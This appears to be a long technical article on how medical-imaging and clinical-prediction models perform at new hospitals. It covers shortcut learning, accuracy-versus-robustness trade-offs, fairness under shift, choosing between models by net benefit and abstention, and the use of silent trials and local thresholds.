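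The line appears most clearly after a rescaling called the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An accuracy of 84.1% becomes 1 and an accuracy of 97.7% becomes 2, so the transform stretches differences near 100%. The fitted line is

Φ⁻¹(A_out) = a · Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b

where A_in and A_out are the accuracies on familiar and new data. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs and tested on a newly collected version of it, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.997). For satellite images from later years, R² was 0.984. For animal photographs from new cameras, it was 0.88 among pretrained networks and 0.54 among networks trained from scratch. Training for longer, using more data from the same source or changing a model's settings usually moved it along the line rather than away from it.

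The line also provides a baseline for judging a method that is supposed to make models more stable. *Effective robustness*, a term Miller and colleagues credit to earlier work by Taori's team, is the amount by which a model's accuracy on new data exceeds the line's prediction:

effective robustness = A_out − Φ( a · Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b )

The table shows four imaginary models and a line with a = 0.7 and b = 0.

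| Model | A_in | A_out | Line's prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.1% | 75.8% | 75.8% | 0 |
| B | 97.7% | 91.9% | 91.9% | 0 |
| C | 84.1% | 80.0% | 75.8% | +4.2 points |
| D | 73.9% | 71.0% | 67.3% | +3.7 points |

Model B has a smaller performance gap than model A, but only because it is more accurate in general. Model C does better on new data than its accuracy on familiar data would predict, which is what a stability method should achieve. Model D is model B with half of its answers replaced by coin tosses. It lies above the line even though it is much worse than B on both datasets. Miller and colleagues point out that this can happen. Effective robustness, like the performance gap, means little without A_out.

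A simple theory, in which two classes form round clouds of points and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary, explains why a line might appear. The classifier's accuracy is Φ(m/s), where m is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary and s is the cloud's spread. If the new data multiply every distance by α and every spread by γ, then Φ⁻¹(A_out) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(A_in) for every such classifier, so they all fall on one straight line. Miller and colleagues prove that the relationship stays nearly linear if the clouds also move in a random direction, provided there are many features and the direction is independent of the classifier. A shortcut breaks this last condition because training makes the model depend on the hospital marker, which changes at the next hospital.

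In the study's only medical dataset, Camelyon17, which contains lymph node images from five hospitals, accuracy on familiar images correlated only weakly with accuracy at an unseen hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar images ranged from about 50% to 95% at the unseen hospital, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Pretraining on ordinary photographs did not strengthen the correlation. Strong augmentation reduced the variation but did not eliminate it.

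Chest X-rays fall between these extremes. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) compared 44 networks, with NIH images as the internal data. On the probit scale, the correlation between internal and external AUC was 0.80 on Vietnamese images, 0.79 on images from Stanford and 0.83 on images from Boston, but only 0.45 on a fourth set, which tested for pneumonia alone. The first three correlations give R² values of 0.62 to 0.69, so the internal score is a useful guide to which network will do well elsewhere but leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

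Mahbub and Biswas also tried to predict external performance without external data. Their score is high when a network's outputs differ much less between two X-rays of the same patient than between X-rays of two different patients. The score correlated with external AUC about as strongly as internal AUC did. It also correlated moderately (0.41 to 0.51) with how far each network lay above or below the line, so it contains some information that internal AUC lacks.

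### Inverse correlation and how model selection hides it

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for such an inverse correlation in Camelyon17. They took ten networks that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. They used ten new seeds for each combination of network and number of passes, which gave 1,000 classifiers. For nearly all of the ten networks, classifiers that were more accurate on familiar images tended to be less accurate at the unseen hospital.

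The differences in accuracy on familiar images were small, so Teney and colleagues also trained a more varied set of classifiers. They trained 24 final layers at a time, with a penalty when two relied on the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies, which made the pattern clearer. As accuracy on familiar images increased, accuracy at the unseen hospital first rose, then fell. This suggests that beyond some point a classifier was fitting details peculiar to the training hospitals.

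The marker example shows one reason earlier studies had not seen this. If a researcher trains models with every value of p from 0 to 1, then keeps only those with at least 89% accuracy at the training hospital, the remaining models score between 50% and 53% elsewhere. She would conclude that this type of model always fails at new hospitals, because she has discarded the ones that score 80% there.

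Pooling models can also hide the inverse correlation. When Teney and colleagues replotted their results using only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, and combined all ten original networks, the correlation disappeared. The plot showed a vertical band of classifiers with similar accuracy on familiar images but widely varying accuracy at the unseen hospital. A large earlier study by Wenzel and colleagues found the same shape and reported no trade-off.

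This criticism also applies to the DomainBed experiments in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on familiar data. It cannot explain all of the disappointing results, because the special methods gained little on average even when they chose settings using images from the test source.

Teney and colleagues found inverse correlations between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data, to varying degrees, on four of five further datasets, none of which they chose to represent clinical practice. The correlations were clearest for research papers from later years and photographs of birds against misleading backgrounds. They also prove that, in a simple linear model, adding any feature whose link to the outcome changes enough between sources lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data, so the marker example is not a special case. They accept that nobody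 knows how often real tasks behave this way, and that the trade-off may hold only for a given kind of network and training procedure. On Camelyon17, other teams had already beaten the study's best accuracies on both familiar and new data by building in extra knowledge about the task.

### Averages that hide failing patients

A correlation can be positive across a whole hospital but negative for most of its patients. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, using 1,800 networks that classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal. They trained the networks on four collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, then tested them externally on 71,433 images from MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

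Across all these images, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy in Boston had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a method called OODSelect to search for a subset of images on which the correlation was as low as possible. OODSelect gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to lower the correlation, while a penalty keeps the subset near a chosen size. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

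Two imaginary networks show how both figures can be true.

| Network | Familiar data | Selected 77% of new images | Other 23% | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 70% | 95% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 80% | 72% | 75% | 72.7% |

Network 1 performs best overall because it does much better on the smaller group, although it does slightly worse on most patients. A developer who saw only the last column would see no problem with it.

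The method searches for images that produce a negative correlation, so finding some is expected. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore tested the subset on networks they had not used to select it, and the negative correlation persisted. It was weaker but still present when the test networks came from a different family than those used in the search, such as a different type of architecture. Random subsets of the same size kept a strong positive correlation, and the images that most networks got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected images are not just a random or especially difficult sample.

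It is less clear what the selected patients have in common. Of these patients, 68% had a label for other pleural abnormalities, compared with 61% of the full set, and the two groups also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. These differences are too small for a doctor to recognise the patients for whom the higher-scoring network is the worse choice. The researchers attribute the pattern to shortcuts, but they did not identify them in the X-rays. Inconsistent labelling might produce a similar result. If the Boston labels follow a different convention for certain findings, a network that has learned the original convention more precisely will appear to make more errors there.

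The effect is also easy to exaggerate. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that some of the best models at the first hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at the second. This is a ranking, and the lowest-ranked model can be only a few points less accurate than the others.

The team found similar subsets in Camelyon17, with 35,000 of 129,838 images at the fourth hospital and 60,000 of 146,722 at the fifth. Other datasets had much smaller ones. In a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the negative correlation was limited to about 6% of the test images. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that popular test sets produce a line because the harmful shortcuts do not change in them. On that view, a strong line reflects the choice of test hospital as much as the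 models.

### Adversarial training and nonrobust features

The studies above compared whole models. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the features that produce the trade-off. They call a feature nonrobust if a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the image can make it point to the wrong class. Such features usually look like noise to a person but can still help a network predict the label.

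To find out how much these features help, the team trained a network on each of five medical image datasets. For every training image the network classified correctly, they picked a class at random and altered the image until the network assigned it to that class. No pixel changed by more than 4/255 of the brightness range, so the image looked the same to a person. They labelled each altered image with its new class and trained a second network on these apparently mislabelled images. The visible anatomy no longer predicted the labels, so only nonrobust features could help the second network predict them.

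The second network nevertheless did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Its balanced accuracy was 59% on nine types of tissue, where guessing would give 11%, and 82% on pneumonia, where guessing would give 50%.

For the opposite test, the team used adversarial training, which discourages a network from using such features. In the version they chose, called TRADES, the network minimises

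loss(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

where δ is the small change that does the most damage. The first term rewards correct answers on the original image. The second, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, penalises the network if its answer changes when the image becomes x + δ. The setting β controls the balance between them, and the team used β = 5.

They then compared these networks with ordinary ones on the original test images and on the corrupted versions from MedMNIST-C. The two datasets with the largest reported effects were:

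| Dataset | Original images, ordinary training | Original images, adversarial training | Corrupted images, ordinary training | Corrupted images, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 88.6% | 76.1% | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans | 82.9% | 72.6% | 27.7% | 60.9% |

Across the five datasets, adversarial training lowered balanced accuracy on original images by 2 to 12 points. On corrupted images, it raised balanced accuracy by 8 to 33 points on every dataset except pneumonia, where ordinary training still did better.

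This is strong evidence of a trade-off between these two training methods, but its size may be different in a clinic because the images were only 32 pixels wide and the corruptions were artificial. Mouton and colleagues also did not train any network on images with similar corruptions, a much simpler remedy that might have closed part of the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy. In *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025) combined adversarial training with augmentation on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound images. They report that this combination was more stable than six other approaches under both deliberate attacks and distribution shift, and that accuracy on unaltered images remained high. Accuracy may still have fallen somewhat, but the result suggests that a developer need not accept a loss of 12 points.

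### Demographic shortcuts at new hospitals

A model can keep its overall accuracy at a new hospital but become less fair there. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a pneumothorax, or to classify whether an X-ray was free of any finding. They defined the fairness gap as the difference between two patient groups in the share of ill patients a network missed or, for the last task, wrongly classified as healthy.

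The researchers first measured how much demographic information each network's features contained by freezing the features and training a new final layer to predict the patient's age, sex or race. Networks whose features contained more of this information also tended to have larger fairness gaps. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to identify normal X-rays. This suggests that many of the networks used demographic information in their diagnoses.

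On familiar data, removing the shortcut had little effect on AUC. Ordinary networks trained to detect an enlarged heart had a fairness gap of 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. GroupDRO and a method that removes demographic information from the features both closed the gap with similar AUCs. But in the normal-X-ray task, networks with smaller fairness gaps had lower F1 scores and larger differences in calibration between groups.

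Networks with a higher AUC on MIMIC-CXR also tended to have a higher AUC on images from other hospitals, in all 16 combinations of task and demographic attribute. Fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between the internal and external fairness gaps was negative in five of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in three more. It was 0.98 for detecting fluid around the lungs with age as the attribute, but −0.50 for pneumothorax with sex and race combined. In the latter case, choosing the fairest network on MIMIC-CXR would tend to give a less fair one elsewhere.

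An earlier version of the study, Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), shows how such a gap can open. A network trained on Stanford images misclassified ill men and ill women as healthy at almost the same rate on images from Stanford. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

That version also compared rules for choosing a network without external data. The team considered only networks with an AUC close to that of the best ordinary one, and judged each rule over 42 combinations of external dataset, task and attribute. On average, choosing the network whose features contained the least demographic information, a direct measure of the shortcut, gave smaller external gaps than choosing the network with the smallest internal gap. The rule would work poorly for a disease such as breast cancer,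 where sex is a real risk factor and removing it would discard useful information.

### Telling a real trade-off from an apparent one

There is no trade-off when better data or pretraining gives a model more stable information, as the sharper scans did in the marker example. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ordinary photographs were more accurate than networks trained from scratch on both familiar and new data. This held for small photographs, satellite images and animal pictures, but pretraining changed the line relating the two accuracies only for the animal pictures.

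More data and larger models are not always better. *When More is Less* (2023) used chest X-rays from four hospitals to test the effect of adding a second hospital's images to the training set. Worst-group accuracy often fell, even though the evaluation included patients from the second hospital, because the new data introduced a correlation between hospital and disease. Equalising disease prevalence between hospitals often helped, but sometimes still left the network worse than one trained on fewer hospitals. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) cites a small pathology foundation model, trained to imitate a larger one, that was more robust to changes of stain and scanner than larger models were.

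A real trade-off requires a feature that improves accuracy on familiar data and reduces it elsewhere. The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that vary only how strongly such a feature is linked to the disease. When Zech and colleagues strengthened the link between hospital and pneumonia, the internal AUC rose and the AUC in Indiana fell. A scatter plot of existing models is weaker evidence because the models differ in many ways at once.

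An apparent trade-off can come from the measure alone. Consider two models whose sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy at 50% prevalence | Accuracy at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 85% | 81% |
| 2 | 75% | 90% | 82.5% | 88.5% |

Each model has the same sensitivity and specificity at both hospitals. But if the benchmark has equal numbers of ill and healthy patients and the new hospital has few ill ones, model 1 seems to have traded stability for benchmark accuracy, because accuracy gives specificity more weight when most patients are healthy. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, favours model 1 at both hospitals.

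Real comparisons are just as sensitive to the choice of measure. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several types of network across public collections. F1 and a related measure, which summarises positive predictive value across levels of sensitivity, fell much more sharply than AUC on external data. The networks usually remained sensitive but lost specificity, so part of the loss may come from alert thresholds that do not suit the new patients.

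Benchmark accuracy also depends on which patients are in the test set. In *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, Wang (2025) estimated how likely patients were to have a condition from what was known before their X-ray. Models had lower AUCs among patients with a high prior probability. A benchmark with few such patients will therefore overstate how well a model would do at a referral hospital that sees many of them.

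Small test sets can also reverse a ranking by chance. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on Stanford's CheXpert collection and tested them on MIMIC-CXR. The table gives the networks' AUCs for pneumothorax, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Network | CheXpert (202 images) | MIMIC-CXR (1,816 images) |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.935 (0.872–0.989) | 0.810 (0.763–0.852) |
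| ResNet-50 | 0.914 (0.809–0.989) | 0.836 (0.795–0.875) |

DenseNet did better than the other network on familiar images but worse in Boston, and the researchers plausibly suggest that it had learned a shortcut. Its saliency maps highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident, correct diagnoses and in all eight confident false alarms, perhaps because many Stanford patients developed a pneumothorax after doctors inserted a catheter on that side. But the networks' intervals overlap widely, and the team had used the same 202 images to decide which version of each network to keep. For fluid around the lungs, the two networks were almost equal in Boston. The shortcut may be real, but these figures are not enough to establish that it caused a trade-off.

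The same caution applies to Mai and Hall's result, because their internal test set contained only 97 images. Averaging over many random seeds reduces the effect of chance in training but does not make those 97 patients more representative.

When the ranking of two models reverses at a new hospital, a developer can first rule out simpler explanations by comparing sensitivity and specificity separately, adjusting the thresholds, reweighting the patients to the same prevalence and calculating a confidence interval for the difference between the models. If the reversal remains, the developer can look for a shortcut and test the models on patients in whom the shortcut no longer matches the diagnosis, such as those with a pneumothorax but no chest tube.

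## Choosing between a more accurate model and a more stable one

If the reversal remains after these checks, someone has to choose between a model that scores higher on familiar data and one that holds up better on unfamiliar data. The choice depends on where future patients will come from and how much harm each kind of error does, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. A small benchmark lead may also be due to chance in which cases the test set includes, and then choosing the more stable model sacrifices no real accuracy.

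### Whether the benchmark lead is real

When two models classify the same images, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the images that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 500 images, 30 are classified correctly by only the first model and 25 by only the second. The first model is then one percentage point more accurate on these images. But if we had no prior reason to favour either model, there is still about a 25% chance that the second is at least as accurate on similar images in general.

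Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, applied this kind of calculation to papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. They reviewed 347 papers on classification or segmentation (outlining a structure in an image). More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers supported the claim with a significance test. The median difference between the best and second-best methods was 0.01, in accuracy for classification and in Dice score for segmentation.

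For the papers that gave enough detail, the team estimated the probability that the runner-up was in fact at least as good as the winner.

| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with enough detail | 43 | 131 |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |
| Probability of a false claim above 5% | 86% of papers | 53% of papers |
| Probability of a false claim above 30% | 58% of papers | 25% of papers |

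The 86% is the share of papers with more than a 5% chance of a false claim, not the share of claims that are false. That chance can never exceed 50% for a method that ranked first. The figures in the table imply that between 19% and 38% of the classification claims are false, and between 9% and 23% of the segmentation claims.

For these estimates, Christodoulou and colleagues had to assume how often two models are right on the same images, because papers rarely report it. They took typical values from other datasets, and their conclusions held when they varied those values. The calculation also accounts only for chance in the choice of test images, not for researchers who try many models on one test set and report the best, so the true share of false claims could well be higher.

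The team calculates that a lead of one percentage point in accuracy is convincing only if the test set has at least 4,000 images. Larger leads need fewer. If one model scores 94% and another 91% on 500 images, and they disagree on 45, the chance that the lead is false is about 1%. With 100 images and the same proportions, it is about 17%.

### Four rules for choosing

Suppose the lead is real. Model A classifies 94% of patients correctly at familiar sites and 80% at new ones, while model B scores 91% and 87%. If a share q of future patients comes from new sites, the expected accuracies in percent are

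A: 94 − 14q  B: 91 − 4q

The two are equal at q = 0.3, so B has the higher average when more than 30% of patients come from new sites. Choosing by expected performance requires forecasting q, which is easier for a hospital buying for its own wards than for a company hoping to sell everywhere. In the average, gains for patients at familiar hospitals also offset losses for patients at new ones, even though these are different people.

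A developer who cannot forecast the mix may prefer the model with the best worst case. That is B whatever the mix, because its lowest score is 87% and A's is 80%. This rule does not account for how many patients the worst case affects. If only 1% of patients came from new sites, choosing B would lower average accuracy by 2.9 points to improve accuracy for that 1%. The worst case is also based only on tested sites, so accuracy could be lower at others.

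A compromise is to set a floor that a model must reach at every site, then choose the model with the highest average among those that pass. With a floor of 85%, only B passes. With a floor of 75%, both pass, and the choice again depends on q. With a floor of 90%, neither passes at new sites, so neither should be used there in its current form. The main advantage of a floor is that it can rule out both models, while the other two rules always select one, even when both are too poor to use.

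The first three rules weight all errors equally. The fourth, greatest net benefit, weights missed cases and false alarms differently. The table uses an assumed pattern of errors, described below.

| Rule | 20% of patients from new sites | 50% of patients from new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected accuracy | A (91.2% against 90.2%) | B (89% against 87%) |
| Best worst case | B | B |
| Highest average with a floor of 85% | B | B |
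| Greatest net benefit at a 10% threshold | A | A |

### When a missed disease costs more than a false alarm

Net benefit counts the cases a model finds and subtracts its false alarms at an exchange rate:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · p / (1 − p)

TP is the number of patients correctly flagged, FP is the number of false alarms, and n is the total number of patients. The threshold p is the lowest risk at which a clinician would act. At p = 10%, the exchange rate is 1/9, so nine false alarms offset the benefit of finding one case.

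The ovarian tumour model that Van Calster and colleagues used flagged 414 cancers and raised 164 false alarms among 894 women, giving a net benefit of 0.443. Treating every woman as high risk would give 0.428, and treating none would give 0. The model's gain of about 0.014 over treating every woman as high risk is equivalent to finding 1.4 more cancers per 100 women with no extra false alarms, much less than one might expect from an AUC of 0.91. Decision curve analysis plots this comparison over a range of thresholds. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) recommends using it alongside the usual measures.

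Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease at every site. At new sites, model A flags too many healthy patients, while model B misses more of the sick ones.

| Per 1,000 patients | A, familiar | B, familiar | A, new | B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 10 | 15 | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 50 | 75 | 190 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.084 | 0.077 | 0.069 | 0.050 |

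A now has the greater net benefit at both kinds of site, so it is the better choice for any mix of the two, even though it is less stable. At new sites it detects 30 more cases than B but also raises 100 more false alarms. This is worthwhile whenever a missed case is worse than about 3.3 false alarms, which corresponds to a threshold below 23%.

The same accuracies are also consistent with a stronger case for B. If A instead missed 60 cases at new sites and raised 140 false alarms, while B missed 20 and raised 110, B would have the greater net benefit once just 15% of patients came from new sites. A developer therefore cannot choose between the models on accuracy alone, however many sites the figures cover. Even a program that declared everyone healthy would be 90% accurate at this prevalence, which is better than B at new sites.

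Some of A's extra false alarms might disappear if the new hospital adjusted the alert threshold, so the comparison is fairest after each model has had whatever local tuning it would get in practice.

### Two mammography models and the strictest requirement

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* that a model with a higher AUC can be worse for a particular job. They used 1,000 past cases to compare two commercial algorithms for detecting cancer on mammograms, both cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. The first had an AUC of 0.928 and the second 0.882.

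In the Safety-Aware ROC (SA-ROC) method, clinicians first set a minimum positive predictive value for calling a case positive without review and a minimum negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are healthy, for calling one negative. The software then tries every possible cut-off on local data to find the widest ranges of high and low scores that meet these requirements. Scores in between form a "gray zone," and a radiologist must read those cases.

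At moderate requirements, below 95%, the first algorithm left fewer cases in the gray zone. With both requirements at 100%, so that no cancer may be among the cleared cases, the second algorithm was better at ruling out disease. It cleared 290 mammograms and the first only 167, a difference of 123 (95% confidence interval 87 to 150). Neither algorithm cleared a case with cancer, because the cut-offs were chosen to prevent that. Kim and colleagues call the first algorithm "operationally less safe", but in practice this means it could safely take less work off the radiologists.

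The reversal is possible because AUC averages over all pairs of patients, while a 100% requirement depends on the most extreme scores. The cut-off has to lie below the lowest-scoring cancer, so a single cancer with an unusually low score can leave little of the range below the cut-off. In simulations, two models that both had an AUC of 0.960 had gray zones of 0.709 and 0.344 on the study's scale.

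This dependence on a few cases is also the result's main weakness. Another 1,000 mammograms would have a different lowest-scoring cancer, and the researchers acknowledge that their confidence intervals may not fully capture this instability. Finding no cancers among 290 cleared cases is compatible with a true cancer rate of about 1%, and the uncertainty is greater still because the same cases determined the cut-off. *Clinical AI Safety Beyond Accuracy* adds that 40% of the mammograms showed disease, far more than in routine screening. Predictive values change with prevalence, so a screening programme would have to find its own cut-offs. The study shows that the algorithms' ranking depends on the requirement, but a hospital shouldn't assume that the second algorithm would perform better on its own patients.

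### Handing uncertain cases to a clinician

The gray zone is a form of abstention, in which a model answers only when its confidence is high enough and leaves the other cases to a clinician. If the model answers a share c of cases, the accuracy of the whole arrangement is

c · (model's accuracy on cases it answers) + (1 − c) · (clinician's accuracy on the rest)

Suppose model A answers 70% of cases at new sites and gets 88% of those right. If clinicians read the remaining 30% and get 85% of them right, overall accuracy is 0.7 × 88 + 0.3 × 85 = 87.1%. With abstention, A is as accurate as B, but clinicians have to read 300 of every 1,000 cases. B could abstain too, so a fair comparison allows the same amount of clinician time for each model.

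Abstention can leave clinicians with a much heavier workload. Leming, Das and Im (2022), in *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI*, trained ten networks to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans from Massachusetts General Hospital. The networks gave an answer only when their average confidence was at least 90%. On later scans from the same hospital, with patients matched for age, accuracy rose from 65% on all 276 cases to 85% on the 117 they answered. The networks had been right on only about half of the other cases, so abstention removed cases they classified poorly, but it left clinicians with 58% of the work.

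At a second hospital, Brigham and Women's, accuracy on recent scans rose from 55% to 90%, but the networks answered only 31 of 293 cases. They disagreed more often on unfamiliar scans and so answered fewer of them, which is how abstention ought to respond to a shift. A hospital that had planned its staffing around the original site's figures would still have had to read nearly nine in ten scans itself.

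These calculations also assume that clinicians decide as well after a handover as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have one or more of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The clinicians first worked without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to see all of a model's predictions or to have the wrong ones replaced by a message saying that the model deferred to them. The table covers the decisions for which the prediction was wrong, plus a few for which it was correct but the researchers withheld it for realism.

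| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments omitted | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra omissions. Some clinicians may have taken a missing prediction for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it. Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, though this comparison was exploratory and the groups differed in other ways. Written cases are also less pressing than real patients, but the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system would abstain less accurately.

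The greatest danger under distribution shift is a model that is wrong and confident. A network that relies on a hospital marker may be very confident whenever the marker is present, so a confidence threshold will not stop its errors. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) points out that methods for deciding when to defer are fitted to data that resemble the intended setting. A change in the balance of diagnoses shifts their decisions. The clearest measurement comes from outside medicine, in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested models on satellite images. The accuracy gained by dropping the least confident 10% of cases fell to zero as the shift grew more severe, and for the most overconfident models, dropping them made accuracy worse.

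Conformal prediction, a more formal method, returns a set of possible diagnoses that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. When the set is too large to be useful, the model abstains and the clinician takes over. The guarantee holds if new patients resemble those used to calibrate the method. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites evidence that the guarantee is weaker than it looks under clinical shift. It also cites a finding that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when calibration looks good overall. A developer who plans to rely on abstention at new hospitals therefore needs to test the confidence score as well as the diagnoses there.

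### One model for every site, or one for each

Instead of choosing between models built elsewhere, the new hospital could train its own. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that researchers and journals put too much weight on whether a model works everywhere. They imagine a hospital whose model helps staff prevent outbreaks by predicting which patients will catch a contagious infection on the ward. The model fails at a partner hospital because only the first hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use. Futoma and colleagues see no reason for the first hospital to stop using it.

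They argue that local practice is often highly predictive, so a model that has to ignore it will be less accurate at each site. They ask instead that a model keep working over time at its own hospital, and that staff understand it well enough to know when to update it. If the first hospital ended its antibiotic programme, it would have to update the model.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* instead proposes isolating the effects of each site's practices on the data, so that a model can learn the patterns of cause and effect in disease that hospitals share. This would also address a weakness in the case for local models, since local practice can change overnight while the biology does not. The kidney injury model was exposed to this risk because it depended on the timing of blood tests.

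Results from health records mostly favour local training when a hospital has enough data. In *Prediction across healthcare settings*, models that predicted which emergency patients would be admitted had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.94 when trained at the site where they were used, and 0.62 to 0.85 when trained at another site and used unchanged. AUC fell less when models were moved between two children's hospitals. Many of the useful predictors were specific to the site, such as which staff were involved.

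In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) measured how much local data a model needs before records from another hospital stop helping. They used intensive-care records from Dresden and from MIMIC-IV, a Boston database. Models that predicted death lost 6 to 12 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) when they moved from one hospital to the other. The team then trained models on increasing numbers of Dresden records, with and without 55,832 Boston records. Adding the Boston data helped at first, but it made the models worse after about 500 local records for logistic regression, 1,250 for a moderately flexible model and 4,250 for an ensemble of decision trees.

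One reason was how the hospitals recorded oxygen. Dresden seems to have entered 21%, the level in ordinary air, for patients who were not on a ventilator. A low value was therefore associated with a lower risk of death in Dresden but a higher risk in Boston, and pooling the records combined these opposite relationships. The break-even points are based on only two hospitals and simple pooling. The Boston data might have stayed useful for longer if the team had corrected the oxygen entries or given local patients more weight.

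The retrained second Epic sepsis model outperformed the first, which Wong and colleagues measured, but this is weaker evidence for local training than it seems, because Epic had also changed the type of model. A general model can also perform well at new sites. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch was tested on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of another health system. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes its performance across health systems as strong but says that such results remain uncommon.

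A general model makes most sense when its predictions rely on biological signs that vary little between sites. Futoma and colleagues mention diabetic retinopathy, as well as research into the biology of a disease, where local habits would mislead. A general model is also the realistic option for a small hospital or a rare condition, because a few dozen cases are too few to train or test a local model. Local models suit outcomes that depend on how a hospital works, such as admission, length of stay or infections caught on the ward, provided that the hospital has thousands of records and staff to maintain the model.

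A developer who already has both A and B can use A at familiar sites and B at new ones. Average accuracy is then 94 − 7q percent, or 91.9% when 30% of patients come from new sites, compared with 89.8% for either model alone. However, a new scanner or a change in coding can make a familiar site effectively new, and A would then be the wrong choice there.

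## Monitoring, recalibrating and updating models in use

A hospital that chose a model for familiar patients needs to notice when its patients, scanners or records change. Before any clinician sees an alert, staff run the model silently on local patients and choose a threshold. They then monitor the model for as long as they use it. When something changes, they have to find the cause and decide whether to correct the data, recalibrate the model, retrain it or withdraw it.

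### Silent trials and local thresholds

In a silent trial, the model scores current patients through the hospital's own systems, but clinicians don't see the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one in Toronto, for a network that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The network's AUC was 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data, but 0.50 on the 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney.

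The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, since the training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG before giving them to the network raised the AUC to 0.84. The team then retrained the network on both datasets, and it reached an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial. If they had retrained it immediately after the first trial, they might never have found the format mismatch.

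*A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that the length of a silent trial depends on how common the outcome is and how far ahead the model predicts. If 4% of patients develop the condition and the hospital wants 100 cases, it needs 2,500 patients. For a model that predicts death within six months, staff must also wait six months after the last prediction. There is little agreement on how to run these trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published examples from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines. Nearly all reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer described comparing the model's outputs with clinicians' findings in the same patients.

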